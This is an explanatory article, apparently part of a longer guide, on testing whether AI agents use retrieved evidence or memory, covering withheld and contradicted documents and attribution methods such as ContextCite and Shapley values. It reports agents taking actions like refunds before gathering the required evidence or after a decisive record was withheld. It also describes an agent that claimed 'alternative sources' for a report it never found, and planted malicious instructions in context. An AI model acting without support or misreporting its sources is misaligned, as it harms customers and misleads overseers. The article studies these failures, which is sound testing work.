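The shop can make a narrower claim that is still useful. If it changes its policy to 14 days, the agent will usually give the new figure. If the search then fails to return the policy, the agent will usually keep answering "30 days", which will now be wrong.

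### Reading other patterns of results

In the table below, the true window is 30 days and the edit changes it to 14. Each entry is the most common answer over repeated runs.

| Intact | Withheld | Contradicted | Closed-book | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Wrong, or refuses | 14 | Wrong, or refuses | The answer depended on the policy |
| 30 | 30 | 14 | 30 | The model read the policy, but memory would have been enough |
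| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | The model relied on memory, or rejected the edit as implausible |
| 30 | 30 | 14 or 30 | Wrong, or refuses | Another copy of the fact, or a strong clue, is still in the prompt |
| 30 | Refuses | 14 | 30 | The model knows the figure, but won't give it without a document |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | The model hallucinated past the policy, using a figure from memory |
| 60 | 30, or refuses | 60 | 30, or refuses | The model took 60 from another part of the same passage |

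The runs with the evidence intact come first because they show whether the original answer was typical. If the original answer was wrong but 95 of 100 intact runs are right, the error was probably due to chance, and altering the evidence won't explain much.

Real results are rarely this clear. A withheld rate halfway between the intact and closed-book rates usually means the remaining documents supply part of the answer. The row with "30" in every column is the easiest to misread, because a model that read the passage but rejected the edit produces the same pattern as one that ignored the passage.

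### What closed-book knowledge predicts

The closed-book run uses the least compute of the four, but it shows only whether an agent knew a fact, and the agent may have known it without using it. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests a version of the assumption that an agent uses what it knows. A point-in-time agent has to make a historical forecast using only documents that existed at the time. In this study, the agent had to use filings published before a cutoff date to predict which of two companies would have higher revenue growth in the next fiscal year. The model may have learned the outcome in training, because its training data is much more recent than the filings.

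Ye first measured what each model remembered. In each probe, Ye asked for one company's revenue in one year, told the model not to estimate, and allowed it to answer "UNKNOWN". An answer within 5% of the true figure counted as correct. Each fact's memory score was the share of its differently worded probes that the model answered correctly. Qwen3.8-27B, with two wordings per fact, answered 49.2% of 252 probes correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with five wordings, averaged 84.1%.

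These precautions are worth copying because a single wording can miss a fact that the model would recall if asked differently, and a model that has to answer will guess. If closed-book runs of the headphones query returned 30, that would not show that the model has memorized this shop's policy, since 30 is an easy guess for a refund window.

Ye then predicted, before running the agents, that they would gather more evidence about the company whose future revenue they remembered better. Each agent did 48 tasks twice, once with the real company names and once with placeholders, to isolate the effect of memory. The prediction failed for both models. Among the tasks where memory was unequal (28 for Qwen and 20 for DeepSeek), Qwen showed no clear shift, while DeepSeek gathered relatively less evidence about the company it remembered better. Using the real names moved DeepSeek's balance of tool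 calls by −0.19 (interval −0.30 to −0.09), on a scale where −1 and +1 mean that every call concerned a single company.

One explanation is that a model has less reason to look up a company whose future it already knows. Ye tested this by putting one company's future revenue into the prompt. The agent's searches barely changed, and the small shifts were compatible with no effect. But in 17 tasks its final choice moved towards that company, and in 4 it moved away. Future information can therefore affect an answer without visibly changing the search, so neither a closed-book score nor a search log is a reliable guide to what influenced the answer.

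The placeholders also often failed to hide the company's identity. When Ye showed the models three anonymised excerpts about a company, Qwen identified it in 65.6% of cases and DeepSeek in 79.2%. A tester who hides the shop's name to keep memory out of the experiment should check whether the model can still recognise the shop from the wording of its policies.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

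Researchers were editing documents to contradict models before agents were common. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) credits Longpre and colleagues with formalising this kind of conflict in 2021. They replaced facts in a passage with similar but incorrect ones and found that models strongly preferred what they had learned in training.

Later models followed the document much more often. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names, with documents in which the answer had been altered by varying amounts. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31.3% of the time, GPT-4o 60.8% and GPT-3.5 62.6%. When only the document was right, the six models adopted its answer 79 to 90% of the time. For every 10-point increase in the probability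 a model assigned to its own answer, it was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models on 450 questions about people and creative works. In the simplest condition, a single false sentence preceded the question. In another, the model first answered from memory, then received the false sentence in the next message, presented as a new source. A further condition, used for 100 of the questions, showed the false sentence but told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

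| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had already answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The figures in the middle column were generally lower for well-known facts. On the most popular third of the subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 71% of the time after committing to an answer. Having already answered made GPT-5.5 less likely to follow the false sentence only if that answer was a real turn in the conversation. When the prompt instead contained "You said" followed by the answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

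The 99% figures include many cases where the model had no correct answer to abandon, since the five models answered only 40 to 62% of these questions correctly without a document. The tests also come from a single independent researcher and used one short sentence, where a real agent would have several retrieved pages. Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between older studies partly to the quality of their edits, since swapping a name can leave the rest of a passage inconsistent with it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it because it didn't vary the quality of the edits.

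Even so, the columns differ too much to ignore when testing an agent. Whether a model "uses" a document depends heavily on the instructions around it, so the contradicted runs have to use the harness's own prompt. The position of the edit also matters, because an agent that wrote "the window is probably 30 days" before opening the policy is in much the same situation as a model that has already answered.

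### Implausible edits, duplicated facts and refusals

A model can take an edited passage into account and still reject it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, where the correct answer was 30 mg. With no document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. A tester who had tried only the 300 mg version would have concluded that GPT-4o ignored the document, even though its answers depended on the figure in the document.

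Random edits can produce absurd claims that go unnoticed. Some of the false sentences that Jeripity Venkata generated named an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and credited the television series *Breaking Bad* to a director who had died decades before it was made. Llama kept its own answer in both cases. For the shop, 14, 21 and 45 days are believable return windows, but 3,000 days is not. Trying several plausible values also helps in case one matches an outdated policy the model remembers.

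Duplicated facts cause a different error. Suppose the policy, a help page and the order confirmation all give 30 days, and the tester changes only the policy to 14. If the model still answers "30 days", it may have read all three documents and given the majority answer. *Memory vs. Context?* treats contradictions within the context separately from contradictions between context and memory, and this edit creates both. Withholding only one copy has the same problem, as Yuan and colleagues found with repeated facts in long documents.

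The remedy is to search the final prompt for every statement of the fact, including paraphrases such as "a month" and dates that imply the window, and to change or remove them together. This measures the effect of the fact rather than of any one document, but Shapley values can divide the credit among the copies. Even a single planted false figure may have less effect when the prompt contains extra documents. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, the rate at which GPT-4o replaced its own correct answer with a wrong one fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. They didn't establish how much of the fall came from documents that supported the right answer and how much from the longer prompt.

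Refusals make the withheld condition hard to interpret. If the shop's harness tells the model to answer only from retrieved documents, the model may well reply that it can't find the policy. "30 days" then falls from 95% to almost zero, and the removal effect looks very large. The agent did need the policy to answer, but the model may already have known the figure. The results should therefore list refusals separately and include a closed-book run for comparison.

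Leaving out refusals and other answers that match neither the model's own answer nor the document's can also distort a comparison between models. In ClashEval, when the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, Llama-3 gave neither in 26.3% of cases, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4o. Llama-3 adopted the document's wrong answer less often than GPT-4o, but it also kept its own correct answer less often.

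### Withholding records from agents that take actions

An agent that issues refunds or updates records can do harm before anyone reads its answer, so it matters whether its actions depend on the evidence. To test this, *From Evidence to Action*, which reports the experiment on 43 cases that withheld a decisive record, also introduces a larger benchmark called SafeActBench. It has 656 cases in six areas, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 of them, the model only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other 570, an agent has to investigate for itself. After investigating, it should take no action in 175 of these cases, a single action in 131, and several connected actions in 264.

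The benchmark tracks evidence with an Evidence Ledger, which records each fact the agent has established, the tool result it came from and the item it describes. If an agent has to refund $49.99 for charge C2, reading "$49.99" on charge C1 doesn't count, because the fact belongs to a different charge. An action counts as supported only if the agent had established every required fact before acting. A fixed program does the scoring, not a judge model. Human reviewers checked 300 of the program's decisions about whether an action was supported and disagreed with five.

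Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each ran in a harness associated with their own family and in a shared harness, making ten combinations. These combinations completed 37.7 to 67.2% of all cases correctly. In single-action cases where the agent tried to act, it first did so before gathering all the required evidence 37.0 to 66.9% of the time. When agents acted only after gathering all the evidence, they succeeded 93.2 to 100% of the time in nine combinations and 83.3% of the time in the tenth.

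Carrying out the action or judging it was therefore rarely the problem. On 100 of the single-action cases, three combinations recognised 95 to 99% of the correct actions as permissible when they were given the action and all the evidence. They completed only 28 to 52% of the same cases when they had to find the evidence and act for themselves. A shop that tests its agent by showing it a complete file and asking "should this refund go ahead?" would badly overestimate how well the agent performs in use.

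The ledger shows only that the agent had the records, which is the weakest sense of using them. An agent could collect every record and then act for an unrelated reason. The paper states that its analysis captures "observable support rather than internal reliance". Its interventions come closer to showing whether the records caused the agent's action, because they change what the agent can find.

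These interventions used three of the combinations, built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models. When one decisive record was withheld, the agents still acted in about half of the runs, 37 to 45 percentage points less often than when they had it. For 22 of the 43 cases, the researchers also changed the record to show that the action was not allowed, which reduced how often the agents acted by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points.

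The two ranges come from different sets of cases, so they can't show whether contradiction affects agents more than absence, as it does in the refund example. On identical cases in the shared harness, the two changes had almost the same effect. The DeepSeek agent acted in 5 of 20 cases under each, and the GLM agent acted in 5 of 22 under one and 6 of 22 under the other.

In 65 of the 66 runs where the agent acted even though the record was withheld, it had called the tool that should have returned the record. We can't tell from the log whether the agent asked for that exact record or noticed that it was missing before acting. To explore this, the researchers showed the agents the tool's responses directly. The number of cases in which the agent acted fell from 23 to 18 of 43 for DeepSeek, from 20 to 14 for GLM and from 23 to 13 for Qwen, though only Qwen's drop was clearly more than chance.

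A false reassurance had a stronger effect and, unexpectedly, made the agents less likely to act. When the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases. Perhaps the claim drew their attention to a record they could not see. But an explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference, so mentioning the gap is not always enough to make agents cautious. A withheld condition should remove the record without comment, because remarks about it can change behaviour more than its absence does.

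Each altered case ran only once per combination, so these results show average behaviour but not which individual actions depended on the record. A run without an action also isn't always a sensible refusal, since four of GLM's 43 withheld comparisons involved an output that the benchmark could not parse as a valid decision.

### Withholding evidence from agents that keep searching

An agent may respond to missing evidence by searching until it runs out of steps. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied this by deliberately breaking a search tool. Their agents answered two-step questions from small collections of ten paragraphs, with at most eight actions per question. In one condition, the tool returned only paragraphs from other questions. After each result, the researchers asked the agent in a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful,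 so that the question could not influence the original run.

The models whose judgements the researchers recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. But even after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to give an answer on at most 7% of questions.

Stopping by itself proves little, because an agent might stop simply because time is running out. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step:

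Δ is the probability that the agent answers now if it judged every result so far useless, minus the probability that it answers now if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful.

An agent that stops because useless results have piled up should have a positive Δ, while one that watches only the deadline should score zero. Without help, the four open-weight models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. Telling them about the step limit mostly changed when they stopped, and showing the three smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop because of it. Having the harness force an answer after five useless results in a row necessarily raised Δ, to between 0.33 and 0.37, but it also raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 points for these four models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Unlike the open-weight models, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped in response to the evidence to some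 extent without help.

Real tools often fail less obviously, for example by returning an outdated page. When the researchers made the useless results resemble relevant ones, the models were somewhat worse at spotting them but still seldom stopped. An agent's remarks in a trace are therefore limited evidence for credit assignment, because an agent can correctly write "This page is irrelevant" without that judgement affecting what it does next.

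When the documents are withheld, an agent may give no answer even if it could answer correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row on 284 questions, and went on to answer only one of those questions unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right, or 40%. A tester who counted only unprompted answers would conclude that it could do almost nothing without the documents. If a run with the documents withheld ends without an answer, the tester should therefore require one at that point and record it separately from unprompted answers.

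## Scoring each passage's influence on the answer

Running a query 100 times with one passage withheld is practical when only that passage is in question, but an agent's context may contain dozens of passages and hundreds of sentences. Scoring methods estimate the influence of each passage or sentence. Most measure how the probability of the recorded answer changes when parts of the context are removed, without generating new answers.

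### The log-probability of a recorded answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester can feed the recorded answer back to the model and read off the probability of each of its tokens, given everything before it. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer R, given the context C and the question Q:

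p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

This takes one pass through the model. For a long answer the product is tiny, so most methods use its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

Suppose the support agent answered "30 days", and with the policy in its context the model gives "30" a probability of 0.95 and "days" 0.99. The answer's probability is 0.94 and its log-probability is −0.06. If removing the policy lowers "30" to 0.60 and leaves "days" unchanged, the answer's log-probability falls by 0.46, to −0.52.

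To score one statement in a longer answer, the tester leaves the earlier part of the answer in place and counts only the statement's own tokens. This can hide a source's influence, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from the context, but the age follows from the sentence before it, so removing the source may barely change the age's probability. Similarly, "you can return them until 14 June" may show no influence from the returns policy if the answer has already mentioned the 30-day window.

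The model must also report probabilities for text that the tester supplies. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) notes that closed frontier models don't expose the token probabilities its tests required. A team using such a model can estimate probabilities from repeated runs, at much greater cost. It could also score the answer with an open model, but the scores would then measure each passage's influence on the open model.

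### Removing passages one at a time

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It removes each passage in turn and records the change:

score(i) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without passage i, Q).

A positive score means the passage made the answer more likely, and a negative score means it made the answer less likely. Leave-one-out takes n + 1 passes through the model to score n passages. That is manageable for ten search results but takes a lot of computation when scoring individual sentences. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering benchmark, average 166 sentences and run up to 872. AttriBoT, a set of shortcuts for leave-one-out, speeds this up by reusing stored computation, scoring groups of passages before individual ones and substituting smaller models.

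*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of model evaluations does not have to grow with the length of the context. Its algorithm measures how the output changes when many tokens are slightly weakened in random combinations, then extrapolates to complete removal. To estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error ε, it needs on the order of √log(1/ε) ÷ ε evaluations. The proof assumes that the model is "stable", which roughly means that the effects of interactions between tokens shrink rapidly as the interactions get more complicated. The paper reports behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, but that model is far smaller than those behind most agents, so it is too early to rely on the guarantee in practice.

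### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite in 2024, and later studies commonly use it as a baseline. It removes many randomly chosen passages at once, then works out which removals affected the answer.

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability 1/2 and delete the others. Record the choice as a list v, with vᵢ = 1 if source i stayed and 0 if it went.
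3. Compute f(v), the probability of the original answer given what remains.
4. Convert this to a logit, log[f(v) ÷ (1 − f(v))]. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a logit can take any value, which suits a linear fit better.
5. Repeat with new random choices, 32 times or more.
6. Fit the equation logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d using LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
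7. Use the weight wᵢ as the score of source i.

In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Using 32 random removals, the fit identified two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer. Ordinary regression would need at least 98 measurements to estimate 98 weights, but LASSO needs fewer because most of the weights are close to zero. The number of measurements it needs grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. The same 32 measurements can also be used to score the sources' influence on each statement in the answer.

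A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one passage while all the others stay, whereas a ContextCite weight measures a passage's average effect when about half of the other passages are missing too.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores with two tests. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k sources with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sources, Q).

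If one method's choices cause a larger drop than another's, it has found more influential sources. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks the whole set of scores. For each of several new random removals, the tester adds up the scores of the remaining sources to predict the effect. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, so an LDS of 1 means the predictions put the removals in exactly the right order. Before deciding whether to trust the scores for a single answer, a tester can leave some removals out of the fit and use them to compute the LDS for that answer.

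The 2024 tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks, which covered questions about one article, questions that need several documents, and news summaries. For both Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. It also beat the baselines in a smaller test with Llama-3-70B. Its LDS was lower when the sources were single words instead of sentences, possibly because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

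In a further test, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context. When the attacks succeeded, the planted text got the highest score in 85 to 99% of cases, depending on the attack, though two of the three test sets had only about 20 cases. In one apparent miss, the researchers had added a string designed to stop Phi-3-mini from summarising an article about Tupper Lake in New York. The model refused, but the highest score went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused to summarise the article without the planted string, so the sentence about the protester was probably the real cause.

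### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose passage A is the shop's returns policy and passage B is a help page, and both give 30 days. The probability of the answer "30 days" is 0.1 with neither passage and 0.9 with either or both.

Leave-one-out gives each passage 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although together they raise the probability by 0.8. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every order in which the passages could enter the context. If A comes first, it adds 0.8 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, the amounts are reversed. Each passage therefore gets (0.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4. For n passages, where f(S) is the answer's probability with only the set S in the context, the general formula is

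Shapley value of i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)].

Always revealing A before B gives A the full 0.8 and B nothing. The table compares this example with one where the answer needs both passages, for instance because B is the order record with the delivery date. In that second example, the probability is 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 otherwise.

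| Measure | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | A 0, B 0 | A 0.8, B 0.8 |
| Shapley value | A 0.4, B 0.4 | A 0.4, B 0.4 |
| Revealing A, then B | A 0.8, B 0 | A 0, B 0.8 |
| Removing both together | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but they are identical in the two columns, even though deleting one page leaves the answer unchanged in the first and breaks it in the second. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two cases, so both measures are worth reporting.

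Duplicates also dilute Shapley values. If ten documents state the refund window and any one is enough, each gets only 0.08 and could rank below a passage with a minor effect of its own. ContextCite's scores shrink faster as copies are added. Without the LASSO penalty, its linear fit gives each of two copies half of the total effect in logits, just as Shapley values would. With five copies, each gets a sixteenth, compared with a fifth under Shapley values, because a copy makes a difference only when the random removal takes out the other four, which happens one time in 16. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear fit to be less accurate when many sources repeat the same information. Grouping the copies and scoring each group as a single source avoids the problem.

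Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every possible subset of the passages, which is over a million runs for 20 passages. The usual way to estimate them, which *TracLLM* (2025) describes for long contexts, is to add the passages one by one in many random orders and average the change each one makes. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies the idea to single tokens. The same averaging can divide credit among an agent's steps, but that involves re-running the agent.

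### Scores from attention and gradients

Some methods use the model's internal calculations instead of removing text. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has many attention heads. For every new token, each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens that set how much information it takes from them. A simple score averages these weights over all heads and adds them up for each passage. In the 2024 tests, this score performed nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini.

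One reason may be that heads do different jobs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show this with a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in Phi-3.5-mini put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the distances mentioned in the answer, while two others concentrated on apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

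score(i) = sum over all heads h of θₕ × (attention from head h to passage i).

AT2 learns the coefficients θₕ that best predict the effects of random removals across a set of training examples. This took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 passes. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one pass. ContextCite uses 32 passes per answer, so AT2 requires less total compute, including training, after about 2,000 answers. The coefficients are specific to one model and have to be learned again for another.

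In tests on three models, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite-style fits with many removals, and better than average attention or gradients. For a reasoning model, the researchers also scored sentences in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. This is useful for agents, because an agent may copy "30 days" from the policy into its reasoning and then answer from there. The policy can then score low and the reasoning high. But because AT2 learns to predict the effects of removals, it probably has the same trouble with duplicates as removal itself.

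Gradient scores measure how strongly the answer's log-probability would respond to a tiny change in each input token. Deleting a passage is a large change, so the gradient can underestimate its effect.

| Method | Cost for one answer and n passages | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 passes | Probability of a supplied text |
| ContextCite | At least 32 passes | Probability of a supplied text |
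| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ passes | Probability of a supplied text |
| Average attention | Little beyond the original run | Attention weights |
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | The model's weights |
| AT2 | Under half a pass, after about 64,000 to train | Attention weights or internal states |
| Liaw and colleagues' algorithm | Depends on the allowed error | The model's weights |

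### Whether the scores separate memory from context

The tests for ContextCite measure how well scores predict the effect of removing text, but an investigator usually wants to know, for example, which passage made the answer correct or whether the answer came from memory. Two 2026 studies tested this directly.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured whether the top-scoring passages help the model answer correctly. They recorded accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only the top k passages and with those passages removed, and defined

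utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) ÷ (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

The correctness score in the table is the square root of their product, for k = 1. The LDS comes from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several documents.

| Method | LDS, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Qwen3 32B | Correctness, Llama 3 8B | Correctness, Qwen3 32B |
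|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| AttriBoT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TokenShapley | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

ContextCite predicted changes in likelihood best, but TracLLM was much better at finding the passage that made the answer correct. Trinh and colleagues conclude that likelihood tests favour methods built on the same kind of removal. This is plausible, but the correctness scores come from a different set of questions, about cybersecurity, and that difference may partly explain the change in ranking.

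The researchers also used the cybersecurity questions to test whether each method's scores could identify which passages a model already knew. They trained each model further on one collection of texts, then gave it six passages per question, three from that collection and three from another that this training had left out. The best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%. None of the methods was designed for this task, and knowledge from brief extra training may behave differently from knowledge from a model's original training.

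The extra training also changed which passages ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues consider this a fault, because a passage that supports the answer should get credit whether or not the model already knows its content. Under contributive attribution, however, a passage contributes less once the model would give the same answer without it, so a lower score is correct. The two views differ on whether a score should measure the effect of the text or the role of the knowledge in it.

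Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods for telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or its context, using the same claims for each. To label the claims, they replaced the original figures in the passages with false ones. They counted a claim as memory if the model kept the original figure, and as context if it switched to the false one. They also had to edit the passages' titles, because leaving the original figure there had roughly doubled the apparent share of claims from memory. After this correction, memory accounted for 1.2 to 15.7% of claims across six models.

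Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from context, so 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model where it was tested. The proposed explanation is that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between the figure it remembers and the one in the passage.

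The best methods averaged 0.79. They compared the model's predictions with and without the context at only the token carrying the disputed figure. The same comparison over the whole sentence averaged 0.67 to 0.70, probably because only one of a sentence's dozen or so tokens carries the figure. For the refund answer, it is therefore better to score "30" than the full sentence. Even this signal was too weak for automatic warnings, since at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

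### Scoring the steps of an agent run

An agent's context builds up over time, so the order of its parts carries information. Qian and colleagues' agentic attribution, from January 2026, starts by dividing the run into components such as user messages, reasoning, tool results and retrieved memories. It then reveals them to the model in their original order and tracks the log-probability of the final action a:

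ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

temporal gain gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.

In the earlier case of the unrequested refund for a delayed parcel, suppose the refund has a log-probability of −9 after the customer's message, −2.5 after the agent retrieves the memory of well-rated refunds, and −0.5 after it writes out its reasoning (the numbers are invented). The memory has a gain of 6.5 and the reasoning has a gain of 2, so the memory is the one to examine more closely.

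Within a component that has a high gain, the method scores each sentence s by adding the two measures introduced earlier, the drop for necessity and the hold for sufficiency. SelfCite, a method for training models to cite, uses similar measures as rewards. Here the context is only the run up to and including that component, written C≤ᵢ. In the sum, the full-context term cancels, leaving

score(s) = drop(s) + hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | C≤ᵢ without s).

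The combined score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. This helps when passages duplicate each other. In the example where either passage is enough, A and B each score log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0, while an irrelevant sentence scores log 0.1 − log 0.9 = −2.2. Leave-one-out would score all three 0.

Qian and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that gives a family financial advice and is instructed to favour extreme frugality. Earlier in the conversation, the user reported buying an expensive gaming laptop against the agent's advice and making money with it. When the user later asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommended it. The report about the laptop had the highest gain of any component. Its top-scoring sentence was the one about the laptop's performance helping the user earn $800, followed by a general remark that buying good tools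 can save money. A developer could reasonably suspect that the agent had generalised from one lucky purchase. But the scores concern only the recommendation the agent made, and don't show what it would have advised without the laptop story.

The method can also expose a made-up source. In another run, the agent failed to find a report online, claimed to have used "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual anyway. The user's request, which had described the report's main findings, had the highest gain.

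The evidence for the method is thin. The researchers tested it on eight runs of one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They designed seven of the runs and took the other from a public benchmark. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have driven each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The method's top-scoring sentence was correct in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the lead is probably two cases. Agreement with the five readers shows only that the method's choices look plausible, because the readers couldn't observe what caused the actions either.

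Because temporal gain scores context in a fixed order, it gives all the credit to the first of two duplicates. If a stored note gives 30 days and the agent opens the policy afterwards, the policy may show no gain even though it would have been enough on its own. Credit can also go to the agent's own words. In a run where a fitness coach avoided heavy exercises, the component with the highest gain was the coach's earlier reply about the user's knee injury, not the message in which the user reported it. Treating that reply as the output and scoring what came before it corrects this. Details in the action can also make the scores misleading. A refund call containing an order number becomes far more likely once the number appears in the context, whatever led the agent to choose a refund.

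### When every passage scores low

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B correctly answered that the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The highest score for any sentence in the article was 0.04, which is almost nothing. The top score was 1.8 for an answer about a musician and 34 for a sentence in a news summary, though scores from different answers aren't strictly comparable, partly because longer statements have more tokens to lose probability on.

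Memory could explain the low scores, because a model that already knows Askin's party doesn't need the article. Repetition in the article could explain them too. One of the listed sentences also mentions "Askin and the Liberals", and a long article about him probably names the party many times. Randomly removing half the sentences would then nearly always leave a mention in place, so every score would be low even if the model had read the party's name in the article. Scores can also be low when the question reveals the answer, an earlier sentence of the answer states the fact, or the linear fit is poor.

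The next step is to remove the whole context and score the same answer again. If the answer's probability drops sharply, the information came from the context, and the low scores were probably due to duplication. If the probability stays high, the model could have produced the answer from memory or by guessing.

Low scores don't show that the model relied on memory, just as a closed-book result doesn't. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any context. When they edited the passages, the model followed the edit in 191 of these cases and kept to its memory in the other 29. Their best signal also did worse on these claims, with an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.78. Low scores are therefore a reason to run the contradicted condition, with the figure changed in every copy, before concluding that the answer came from memory.

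### When a fixed answer hides a change in behaviour

A score based on one recorded text measures a passage's influence on that text only, but the agent could have produced many other outputs. Suppose a passage changes the probabilities of the agent's next action as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Next action | With the passage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Ask for the order number | 0.40 | 0.55 |
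| Anything else | 0.15 | 0.03 |

A passage can change the agent's action even when its leave-one-out score is small. Suppose the probability of issuing a refund is 0.45 with the passage and 0.42 without it. If the agent issued the refund, the passage scores only log(0.45 ÷ 0.42), or 0.07. But if a refund is the most likely action with the passage and asking for the order number is the most likely without it, an agent that always takes the most likely action would issue the refund only when it has the passage.

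The score can also overstate a passage's influence. Without the policy, the model might be more likely to write "thirty days from delivery" than the recorded "30 days after delivery". The probability of the recorded wording would then drop sharply, giving the policy a high score even though the customer would receive the same information.

Scoring against fixed text also misses indirect effects. For example, the order record led the agent to the returns policy for outside sellers. Deleting the record from the finished context leaves that policy in place, so "30 days" remains likely and the record scores close to zero.

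The scores are therefore safest to use as a shortlist. If 32 passes narrow 40 passages to three, it becomes practical for the tester to withhold and contradict those three, generate new answers and compare their meaning. Because low scores can be wrong too, the tester should also generate a few answers with groups of low-scoring passages removed.

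## Checking citations and the model's own account of its sources

Many agents cite passages in their answers, so a list of possible sources may exist before anyone computes an influence score. A citation such as "30 days [1]" is incorrect if passage 1 doesn't support the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct but unfaithful if the passage supports the statement but didn't influence it.

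An answer can be false even when its citation is faithful. When Abbas and colleagues changed the date in passages about the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages. The citation was faithful because the model did get the date from the passages.

### Scoring support

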